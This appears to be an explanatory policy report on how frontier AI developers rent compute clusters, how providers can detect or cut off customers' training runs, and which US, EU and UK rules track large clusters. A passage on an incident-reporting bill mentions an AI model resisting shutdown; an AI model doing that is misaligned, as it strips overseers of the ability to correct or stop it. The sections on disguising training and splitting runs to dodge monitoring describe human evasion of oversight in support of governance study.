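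The H200s that Anthropic has reportedly given up are more promising for smaller developers. At the reported $5 per GPU-hour, the run in the example would cost about $347 million, and 50,000 H200s could finish it in 58 days. But SpaceX might rent the whole block to another large developer. It is also unclear how competitive a model of that size would be by 2027.

Large developers were still increasing their share of the world's compute in 2026. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's was probably growing even faster. If the two companies started at 20% of world compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would use about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this a "naïve illustration", and the chip industry would probably slow them down first. Epoch AI also considers the two companies the most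 likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in GPU rental prices in early 2026.

While compute is this scarce, a cluster that becomes free tends to go to whoever can pay the most, usually an existing frontier developer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. New developers would benefit more from short terms in a glut, when providers have to look for customers. The fall in small-cluster rents in November could be the start of a glut, but it covers only one month.

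### When the provider also sells a competing model

Financial Express reports that Anthropic tells investors it competes for compute with very large technology companies, "many of which develop their own competitive AI models". A compute provider that develops its own models has an extra reason to take capacity back. Besides renting the chips to a customer that pays more, it can use them to improve its own model while making it harder for a competitor to train one.

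Google constantly has to choose between renting TPUs to customers such as Anthropic and keeping them for DeepMind. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly less than half. When demand for Gemini exceeded Google's capacity in June, Google rented GPUs from SpaceX and kept supplying Anthropic. Customers don't necessarily lose their chips when a provider runs short, particularly if they have long contracts.

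Investing in a customer can also reduce the conflict. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, so they benefit if Claude succeeds. Microsoft built much of its AI business around OpenAI and now also sells compute to Anthropic. According to the news site Observer, this strengthens Microsoft's position whichever of the two gets ahead.

But an investor may ask for rights that an ordinary provider wouldn't get. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It draws on information the FTC ordered the companies to provide. According to the report, the cloud companies held equity and rights to a share of revenue, and some had consultation, control or exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the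 money they received on the investor's cloud services.

The staff were concerned that the partnerships could reduce other companies' access to compute and engineers, make it more expensive for the developers to switch providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about their partners.

The later SpaceX deals raise these concerns to different degrees. Switching is less of a problem because Anthropic can leave on ninety days' notice, and neither company has disclosed any exclusivity. Access to compute is more of a problem because SpaceX can take back chips for Grok on the same notice. The FTC staff report doesn't restrict this, since it is a study and creates no duties for providers.

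### Would the proposed remedies protect a developer whose provider leaves?

Several of the proposed remedies are designed for customers that want to leave their provider, but a developer whose provider ends the contract wants to stay until it finds a replacement.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose non-discrimination and separation rules for cloud companies, drawing on the rules for railroads, telephone networks and other utilities. A non-discrimination rule would require a cloud company to treat customers fairly and not favor its own AI business. A separation rule would prevent a company from owning both a cloud service and a business that depends on it. Both remain proposals in the United States.

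A non-discrimination duty could protect Anthropic if it also covered decisions to end a contract. SpaceX then couldn't remove Anthropic just to help Grok, though it could still end the contract for a neutral reason, such as a higher offer from another customer. The duty would be hard to apply to a full cluster. If two developers each want all of Colossus 1, the provider can't treat them equally without splitting it, and half may be too small for either developer's training run. A regulator would need a rule for rationing, such as giving existing customers priority, which would make it harder for new developers to rent compute.

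Separation could make compute more secure for developers with long contracts, because SpaceX would no longer have a reason to take chips back for its own model. SpaceX would still have a reason to raise the rent, though. Separation might leave fewer short contracts for other developers, because a provider with no AI business couldn't use returned chips itself.

The EU Data Act's switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025. A provider can't require a customer to give more than two months' notice before starting to switch. The provider then normally has 30 days to help complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days isn't technically feasible. It must keep the service running during the switch and let the customer retrieve its data for at least another 30 days. It can charge the customer for the cost of switching until 12 January 2027, but not after that. It can still include an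 early termination fee in a fixed-term contract.

The two-month limit applies only to the customer's notice. The act sets no minimum notice for a provider that wants to end the contract, so it wouldn't have prevented a provider from leaving on ninety days' notice, or even thirty. A customer that has been given notice might try to gain time by starting a switch, because the act lets customers extend the switching period once. But it's unclear from the act whether this would delay a termination the provider had already begun.

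The act may not fully cover large clusters. It applies to services for customers in the EU, so it doesn't help an American developer that rents chips in Memphis. It defines a cloud service as access to a "shared pool" of computing resources, and a provider could argue that a cluster reserved for one customer isn't shared. Services that are mostly custom-built for one customer, and that the provider doesn't sell widely, are exempt from some of the technical duties and from the ban on switching charges, but not from the two-month limit.

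In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for some customized services, but only under contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025. The proposal wouldn't give any customer more protection against a provider that leaves.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, and that customers had difficulty switching providers. The causes included fees for moving data out, technical differences between clouds, and the way Microsoft licenses its software for use on competing clouds.

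The investigation imposed no remedies. It recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal designation that would let the CMA set rules for how they behave. Rules on the problems the investigation found would make it cheaper for customers to leave either company, but wouldn't oblige either company to keep a customer. The recommendation doesn't cover SpaceX or the neoclouds.

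A government could own a cluster and rent it to developers or let them use it for free. This would help a developer that has lost its provider only if the cluster is large enough, is open to companies, and has free capacity when the developer needs it.

Isambard-AI, the UK's largest public AI cluster, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GPUs. At 40% utilization, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take it about 530 days, so it is far more useful for academic research than as a replacement for a commercial cluster. The EU's planned "AI gigafactories" would have about 100,000 advanced chips each. Even if these were no faster than H100s, one site could finish the same run in about a month. California has set up a consortium to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, under a law signed in September 2025. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027.

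A public cluster could have fairer rules for ending access, because a government can require its operator to give reasons and longer notice. But it can also fill up, so to help a developer within ninety days, the operator would have to keep chips free in advance. Setting aside 32,000 H100s, enough for the run in the earlier example, would give up about $660 million a year in rent at March 2026 prices. The operator could rent them out on very short terms until someone needed them, but it would then have to end another developer's access at short notice.

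## What can a compute provider see and stop?

A compute provider usually knows who its customer is, how many chips the customer rents, and for how long. It can often work out whether those chips are training a model or running one, although a customer can make this harder. It normally can't see what data a model learns from or what the model can do. Because the provider controls the machines and the network, cutting off a customer is technically simple, but it is much harder to know whether there is a good reason to do so.

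### Providers as intermediaries

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require providers to run Know-Your-Customer (KYC) checks, which banks use to establish who their clients are. The checks would cover only customers whose compute use passes a threshold set to catch frontier models. One attraction is that a provider can shut off rented access at any time, while a government can't recall an exported chip.

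Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a customer's bill into an approximate FLOP total. Egan and Heim expect most large customers to complete the check when they sign, because large orders go through a sales team anyway. For the rest, the provider would keep a running total, send warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and end access if the customer reached the threshold before completing the check.

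At Colossus 1, where 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 13 days, the 80% warning would leave the provider less than three days to look into the company's owners. For a cluster of this size, the provider has to do that check before the contract starts.

Such a scheme also needs a regulator that enforces it. Egan and Heim point out that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

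Heim and colleagues widened the proposal in 2024 and gave providers four roles:

- **Securing the site.** The provider guards the building, updates the hardware's built-in software and protects the network, while the customer protects its own accounts and code. Heim and colleagues think good practice on both sides stops most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not hackers backed by a state.
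- **Keeping records.** The provider keeps data on who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a model to its developer after an incident.
- **Verifying customers.** The provider checks what customers claim, for example that they trained several small models and not one large one.
- **Enforcing rules.** The provider refuses, slows, pauses or ends access. It can easily close an account, but it can't block one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

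### What each kind of data shows

The table is based mainly on Heim and colleagues' list of the data that providers hold.

| Data | Examples | What a provider can infer | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Registration papers, owners, payment details, IP addresses | Who is renting | Shell companies, forged papers, hidden subletting |
| Billing data | Number and type of chips, hours, data moved in and out | The most compute the customer could have used | Doesn't show how the customer divided it among jobs |
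| Power and network measurements | Electricity use, traffic between machines | Whether a large job looks like training or inference | Customers can disguise jobs, at a cost |
| Readings from the chips | How busy the cores and memory are | The same, often more precisely | Hard to collect if the customer runs all the software |
| Contents of jobs | Code, training data, weights | What the customer is building | Providers normally may not look |

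A provider starts an identity check by collecting the customer's proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and "beneficial owners", the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The provider then compares these with government registries and sanctions lists. Very few companies rent enough compute to train a frontier model, so a provider can investigate each one thoroughly. A determined customer may still hide behind a shell company or rent through a firm that sublets the chips. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate subletting too.

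Compute accounting means estimating how much compute a customer has used. The simplest method applies the standard formula for training compute to the number of chips, the rental time and an assumed utilization. It needs only billing data, which is very hard for customers to falsify. Readings from the chips can replace the assumed utilization with a measured one.

Even the simple method depends on its inputs. Heim and colleagues say that reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilization. With the usual peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, the same formula gives about 38,000. Using the higher figure as the trigger for checks would be too lenient, because a customer with 40,000 chips could cross the threshold without being checked.

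A provider can also learn little about individual jobs from the total, since ninety days at Colossus 1 could go into one run far above the threshold or several just below it. Some training can be important despite using relatively little compute. OpenAI's o1 model gained a lot of ability from extra training in reasoning, which Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. A developer that brings a finished model to a rented cluster and adds only this kind of training could stay far below 10²⁶ FLOP there.

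### Telling training from inference

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a customer is running. A customer that orders tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network probably plans to train a large model. Once the job starts, Heim and colleagues expect training to show steady chip use, regular traffic between machines and little traffic to the outside world. The six commercial providers they interviewed said that providers often already collect such data to improve their service.

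*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed two unsolved problems: how to classify computing jobs without exposing private data, and how to classify them when customers try to fool the classifier. Researchers have since made progress on both.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. None of these reveals the customer's code, data or weights. They ran 1,404 tests on nine GPU models and trained software to recognize patterns in the readings. The software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs, which were of a type it hadn't seen before.

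Even accurate detection software can raise many false alarms if hidden training is rare. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs that customers say aren't training, and ten of them are. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates for undisguised jobs, the software would find all ten but also flag about 30 jobs that aren't training, so three out of four alarms would be false. A provider with a handful of very large customers can follow up every alarm, but a general cloud company with thousands of customers may not be able to.

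*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200 ten million times a second from outside the chip, where the customer's software can't alter the readings. With five seconds of data, a classifier could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen before.

Neither experiment came close to the scale of a frontier cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at a time, and few providers will attach a fast probe to every chip in a cluster of 220,000.

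### A cluster with one customer

The provider of a dedicated cluster can easily tell who the customer is and put a limit on its total compute. SpaceX knows that Anthropic is using Colossus 1, and can calculate the most compute Anthropic could use from the number of chips. It is harder for a provider to tell what the compute is used for, because the customer may control all the software. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer doesn't control the operating system underneath its jobs. But the customer does control it in a bare-metal contract like CoreWeave's with OpenAI, so the provider may not get reliable readings from the chips.

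The provider can still monitor electricity use and network traffic. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for signs of training in a whole site's power use. During each training step, the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, so the site's demand rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no steady rhythm because users' requests arrive at random. The rhythm of training drifts, for example when chips overheat, so the researchers used a sonar method that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

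The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data at two meter readings a second, with false alarms 1% of the time. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but over a full day the method detected at least 87% of the disguised runs.

In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%. If that holds for large runs, a disguised run equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP would take 25 to 48 days at Colossus 1 instead of 13. It would still fit into a ninety-day notice period.

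These results come from simulated data. The simulation gives one main job 90% of the site's peak power, so a cluster divided evenly between training and inference could give different results. The method also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm can trigger it. It is still promising for a site like Colossus 1, where a single meter could cover one customer's entire operation. SpaceX can probably tell whether Anthropic trains models there, though outsiders don't know.

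Even a perfect classifier wouldn't show what a model is for. Training a model to write software and training one to break into it could use the same chips and similar amounts of power. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare their planned workloads and investigating if the measurements don't match. That would catch a customer that declares inference and trains a model instead, but not one that lies about what it is training a model to do.

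### Verifying a job without exposing it

To check the subject of a training run, someone has to verify its code or data. Customers won't want a provider to read either, and most contracts forbid it. Confidential computing might allow a check without letting the provider read them. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that the provider's own software can't read. Nvidia's H100 chip has one.

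The protected area can also produce evidence about what runs inside it. The chip measures the code or counts its own operations, then signs the result with a secret key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that a verifier can use the signature to confirm the measurement came from that chip. A developer could then prove it had run a required safety test, or had not used a certain dataset, without handing over the model.

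Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use, and that less work had gone into applying them to training than to tests of finished models. A signed measurement also covers only the chips that produce it, so a developer could have its declared work verified on one cluster and do undeclared work on another.

### Splitting a run among three providers

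Suppose a law requires providers to report any customer that uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP for training. A developer wants to do a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days without being reported, so it splits the run across three providers. The figures in the table are for H100s at 40% utilization, assuming no efficiency is lost by splitting the work.

| | All three at once | One after another |
|---|---|---|
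| Chips at each provider | 21,400 for 90 days | 64,300 for 30 days |
| FLOP at each provider | 0.67 × 10²⁶ | 0.67 × 10²⁶ |
| FLOP per second at each provider | 8.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Over the reporting threshold? | No | No |
| Fast enough to pass it within 90 days? | No | Yes |
| Other evidence | Regular traffic between the providers | A checkpoint moving from one provider to the next |

No provider has to report anything in either case, even though the developer uses twice the threshold. If the developer uses all three providers at once, each provider reaches Egan and Heim's 50% warning after about 67 days and never reaches the 80% warning. If the providers combined their records, they would see the total pass 10²⁶ FLOP on day 45.

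Heim and colleagues recommend measuring the rate of computation as well as the total. This catches a developer that moves from one provider to the next, because the developer needs a very large cluster at each. Short contracts make such moves easier, since a developer can leave with a checkpoint after a few weeks. In 2026, though, a developer would have struggled to find three clusters that large available for a month each.

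Measuring speed doesn't catch a developer that splits a training run among several providers at once. Splitting a run used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results at every step. Newer training methods exchange them much less often, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that this makes splitting a run among providers significantly more feasible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (weights) across continents. Frontier models are far larger, so these results don't show that the method works for them.

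The exchanges also show up in network traffic. A site sending out an hourly update for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, would send 48 terabytes a day, while a million written answers of 1,000 words each come to about six gigabytes. Providers measure outgoing data and often charge for it, so they could notice the difference, although a customer could try to mask the pattern.

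Spending can also reveal a secret training project. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, under the limits of one proposed international agreement, would cost roughly $441 million. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the cost would be several billion dollars. The paper therefore recommends financial investigations to find such projects. But these sums include buying the hardware. Renting the chips in the example would cost about $326 million at March 2026 prices, or $109 million per provider, which might not stand out among a large developer's other bills.

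In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist are optimistic that regulators could detect this kind of splitting, which researchers call "compute structuring" after a trick criminals use to avoid banks' reporting limits. Rahman and Tajdari point out that detection depends on whether each provider can recognize training on its own machines. If one of the three mistakes the job for inference, the combined total will be too low.

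Providers would also have to share information about their customers, which US competition law may restrict. Egan and Heim suggest a technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their customer lists without revealing the others. But it won't find a match if the developer signs up with each provider through a different shell company. A match alone wouldn't prove much either, because large developers such as Anthropic, which has at least six providers, have ordinary reasons to use several.

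A well-chosen threshold makes splitting a training run harder. Heim and colleagues argue that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide a next-generation run, and few providers have enough chips. The developer in the example needs only three because its run is twice the threshold.

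Some critics doubt that these controls can work in the long run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarizes the internet scholar Milton Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over all distributed computing. The objection would be strong if developers could train frontier models on scattered machines, but in 2026 they were still paying billions of dollars for very large clusters, which suggests that training on scattered machines isn't yet competitive.

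### When the provider is also a competitor

The measurements that help a provider detect training are also useful to a competitor. SpaceX could use chip-hours, power use and network traffic to estimate when Anthropic starts a large run, how long the run takes and how efficiently it uses the chips. The traffic between machines may also reveal how Anthropic divides a model among them. Heim and colleagues say providers would need clear rules on how they collect, store and use such data. If a provider trains its own models, a sensible rule would keep the data away from the people who train them.

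A duty to report customers creates another conflict. Heim and colleagues worry that a provider with close financial ties to a developer might help it file false reports, and they suggest outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. A provider that competes with the developer has the opposite incentive, and could report it on weak evidence or use a suspected violation as an excuse to take back the chips it rents out. A rule that lets the provider report suspicions but leaves the decision to a regulator would reduce this risk.

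The greatest danger to the customer is theft of its model. The weights must be in the chips' memory while the model runs. Encrypting stored files and network traffic doesn't protect them there, because an ordinary chip decrypts data before using it. Confidential computing adds encryption "in use", which keeps the provider's software out of the protected area while the chip is working. The customer can withhold the key to its weights until the chip proves that it is running the right software.

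This makes secret copying much harder, but the customer still has to trust the chipmaker, and the provider's staff can physically open the machines. Providers commonly log which employees access customer data and whether they had permission. These logs deter individual employees more than they would deter a provider that had decided to steal a model.

Encryption in use hides the customer's code and data from the provider, and therefore from a regulator that relies on the provider for information. The provider can still see the number of chips, the power they draw and the amount of traffic. A customer can therefore protect its weights without hiding that it is doing a large training run.

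### When providers have cut customers off

Two well-known cases show how quickly a provider can act over a customer's conduct. Neither involved a frontier developer.

Amazon's cloud business stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, in January 2021. On 9 January, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, it told Parler that service would end the following night and that it had already reported 98 posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach, but on 21 January a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler returned with another host after about a month offline.

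Microsoft took longer in 2025, when less of the evidence was public. On 6 August, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered an outside review. On 25 September, 50 days after the report, it announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. Microsoft's other contracts with the Israeli military continued.

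In both cases, the provider used its acceptable-use rules, which allow much faster action than a ninety-day exit. But Parler's posts were public, and journalists exposed what Unit 8200 was doing. That May, Microsoft had said that its reviews found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. Outsiders might get no such warning of a dangerous training run.

Both providers could also afford to lose the customer. SpaceX, by contrast, gets about a third of its revenue from Anthropic, so it would have a strong reason to wait for better evidence before cutting Anthropic off.

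A provider that waits to act gives the customer time to leave. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted. A developer that expected to lose access could copy a finished model off the provider's servers in minutes and run it elsewhere.

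## What have governments proposed for tracking large clusters and their users?

Governments have tried to track AI compute at four points: the cluster, the company that operates it, the training run and the developer. The US government proposed rules covering the first three in 2023 and 2024, but hadn't finalized them when President Trump revoked the executive order they were based on in January 2025. The main AI laws in the EU and the US states now apply to developers. They don't require anyone to report that a cluster has been rented out, has changed customers or is about to lose a customer.

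### Reporting clusters and training runs

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies developing powerful models would describe their training plans, security and safety test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large cluster would report its location and total computing power.

Biden's AI executive order set temporary reporting thresholds for both models and clusters. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* quotes them as more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster in a single data center. The article notes that the order didn't specify the numerical precision at which to count operations. The cluster threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s in a 16-bit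 format, or 50,000 in an 8-bit format, where the chip is twice as fast.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed making this a regular duty. Under the draft in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email the department on the 15th of January, April, July and October if it was doing anything above either trigger or planned to within six months. Commerce would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After reporting once, it would have to keep filing until it had confirmed for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to report.

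The draft raised the minimum network speed for a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center. The second change meant an owner could no longer avoid the duty by splitting a fast cluster between two neighboring buildings.

The two triggers don't match very well. At 40% utilization, a cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second finishes a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A cluster a third of that size, or about 32,000 H100s, takes about 90 days. So a company could rent out the smaller cluster for one notice period, long enough for a reportable training run, without having to report the cluster.

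A customer may also not have had to report a cluster it rented. The draft applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, but under a service agreement the provider keeps possession. On that reading, SpaceX would have reported Colossus 1, and Anthropic would have reported only its large training runs there. Anthropic might have had to report the cluster as well as the training runs for the Broadcom chips it leases, because a lease could count as possession.

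Commerce based the rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defense. The department had already used this power in January 2024 to send a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing such models. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the triggers at the time. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect the reports, and no final rule appears to have followed.

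### Making cloud companies identify their customers

A separate Commerce proposal of 29 January 2024 would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records about them and certify their procedures to Commerce each year. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, providers would also have had 15 days to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be used in cyberattacks.

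Of the federal proposals, only this one would have had providers tell the government who was using their chips. But it covered only foreign customers, so it wouldn't have produced a report about Anthropic or Google at Colossus, or about any other US developer renting from a US provider.

The rule also implemented an order on cyberattacks that Trump had signed in January 2021, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. Revoking Biden's order therefore removed the legal basis for the AI reports but not for the identity checks. Commerce seems to have left both requirements unfinished.

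### What SB 1047 would have required of cluster operators

California came closest to regulating the rental relationship itself. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Most of the debate was about the bill's duties for developers, but one section covered anyone operating a cluster with a peak capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

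These duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which at first meant one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The operator had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the cluster for
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model
- repeat both checks before each further use on that scale
- log the internet addresses and times of the customer's access
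- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

The last duty required operators only to be able to shut a customer down. The bill didn't say when they had to do it, and it gave no official the power to order them to. Providers can already disconnect a customer, so the main change would have been a requirement to prepare to do it quickly and completely.

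The duty to check before "each" use would have been hard to apply to a dedicated cluster, because Anthropic has all of Colossus 1 continuously and SpaceX may not be able to tell where one training run ends and the next begins. A new customer would have been a clearer case, since the operator would have had to check that customer before handing over the machines. The attorney general would still have learned of the new customer only by asking for the records.

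The bill's fines for operators started at $50,000 and were capped at $10 million for a set of related violations. That cap is less than Anthropic pays SpaceX for a single day at either the June or the October rate. It's unclear whether the bill would have applied to a cluster in Tennessee.

Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He didn't specifically criticize the cluster duties, but California left them out of the law it passed the following year.

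### The laws now in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. (The act calls the developer the "provider", which here means the provider of the model, not of compute.) This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026.

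Under Commission guidelines, developers should estimate a run's compute before it starts, so the notification can arrive before the model has been trained. They must also document how much compute and time the training took, but not who owned the chips.

The EU's energy-efficiency rules require operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to submit annual reports to a European database, including the names of the owner and the operator. The reports are meant to measure energy and water use, so they don't list who rents the machines.

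California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and has extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The larger developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. According to the text in Counsel Stack, they can do this confidentially, every three months by default.

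Losing access to a cluster doesn't count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, even if the developer has to move its most capable model to another provider within weeks. Theft of the model's weights during the move would count only if it led to death or injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with developers registering from November 2026. It resembles SB 53 but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, at 72 hours. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan groups Illinois' SB 315 with these two. It describes a federal bill that would override parts of all three, covering developers' duties to be transparent, undergo audits and report incidents. This suggests that SB 315 doesn't regulate clusters either.

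As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private organizations to check developers' safety work and certify AI models. Developers that obtained a certificate would have had some protection from lawsuits. That version did not require cluster operators to report anything.

None of these state measures appears to require anyone to report a rental contract, its termination or a change of provider. A regulator could perhaps ask about these during an investigation, but it would first have to know that something had happened.

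### Bills in Congress in 2026

The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, introduced in the House on 8 June 2026, is the federal bill closest to a cluster register, although it is about pollution. It would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report annually to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency would publish the reports, apart from confidential business information, and could fine an operator whose report was more than six months late. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a 2024 version in which reporting was optional.

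Fifty megawatts can power roughly 24,000 GB300 chips, by SemiAnalysis' conversion. The bill would therefore cover many clusters too small for the 2024 trigger but large enough to train a frontier model within months. It would reveal where they are and who operates them, but not the customers' names, though Congress could add those to the report operators would already be filing.

Senator Bernie Sanders' bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), also applies to facilities. It would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards, and LegisLetter's *S. 4214* gives the main threshold as 20 megawatts. The moratorium wouldn't prevent existing clusters from changing hands, and it might make such transfers more common, because renting from an existing owner would be one of the few ways left to expand.

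Most other bills apply to developers. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, uses the 10²⁶ threshold and adds two tiers based on money:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model, report incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual audit, public registration |
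| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

Rent for training chips would count as development spending, so a developer couldn't stay in a lower tier just by renting. But a developer would leave the lowest tier, which doesn't require registration, only if it met both the spending and revenue conditions. A well-funded company with no product could spend $10 billion on rented compute and remain in that tier because it had no revenue. A newcomer that did one 10²⁶ run, at a cost of about $163 million at March 2026 prices, would also remain there unless it spent heavily on other work.

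A developer that reaches the large tier would have 90 days to publish its framework and hire an auditor, or until a year after the law passes, whichever is later. SpaceX's notice period is also 90 days, so a developer could rent a cluster, train on it and return it before its first framework was due.

The bill was still far from becoming law in December. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. The new version would add disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors and would override only weaker state laws. If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January, it will have to be reintroduced.

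Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill based on its June framework. The framework's rules would cover developers of very large models that have annual AI revenue above $500 million or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill's requirements include safety tests, public reports and outside review, with incident reports going to the Commerce Department. As described, the bill would give the government little information about who owns the machines that run Anthropic's models, though it would provide a lot about the models themselves.

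Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models based on their capabilities rather than compute. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Commerce Department would decide which models have dangerous capabilities, and their developers would have seven days to report problems such as stolen weights or a model resisting shutdown.

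The executive branch did little to revive domestic compute reporting. In June the White House issued an order asking developers for early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Commerce issued an interim rule about rented compute on 16 November, but it concerns Chinese developers using restricted chips in other countries.

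### Who reports when a cluster changes hands?

Quarterly reports under the 2024 proposal were due 90 to 92 days apart, so an entire notice period could fit between two of them. The table shows how much training Colossus 1 could do before a report was due, assuming, as before, 220,000 H100s at 40% utilization.

| Measure | Longest gap before a report | FLOP in that time | Would the report reveal a new customer? |
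|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule, proposed September 2024 | 92 days | 7.0 × 10²⁶ | Only if the customer reported a large run itself |
| US customer-identification rule, proposed January 2024 | 15 days | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Only a foreign customer training a large model |
| SB 1047, vetoed | No routine reports on customers | – | No, but the operator's records would |
| EU AI Act, in force | 14 days | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | No |
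| AI Environmental Impacts Act, pending | One year | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | No |

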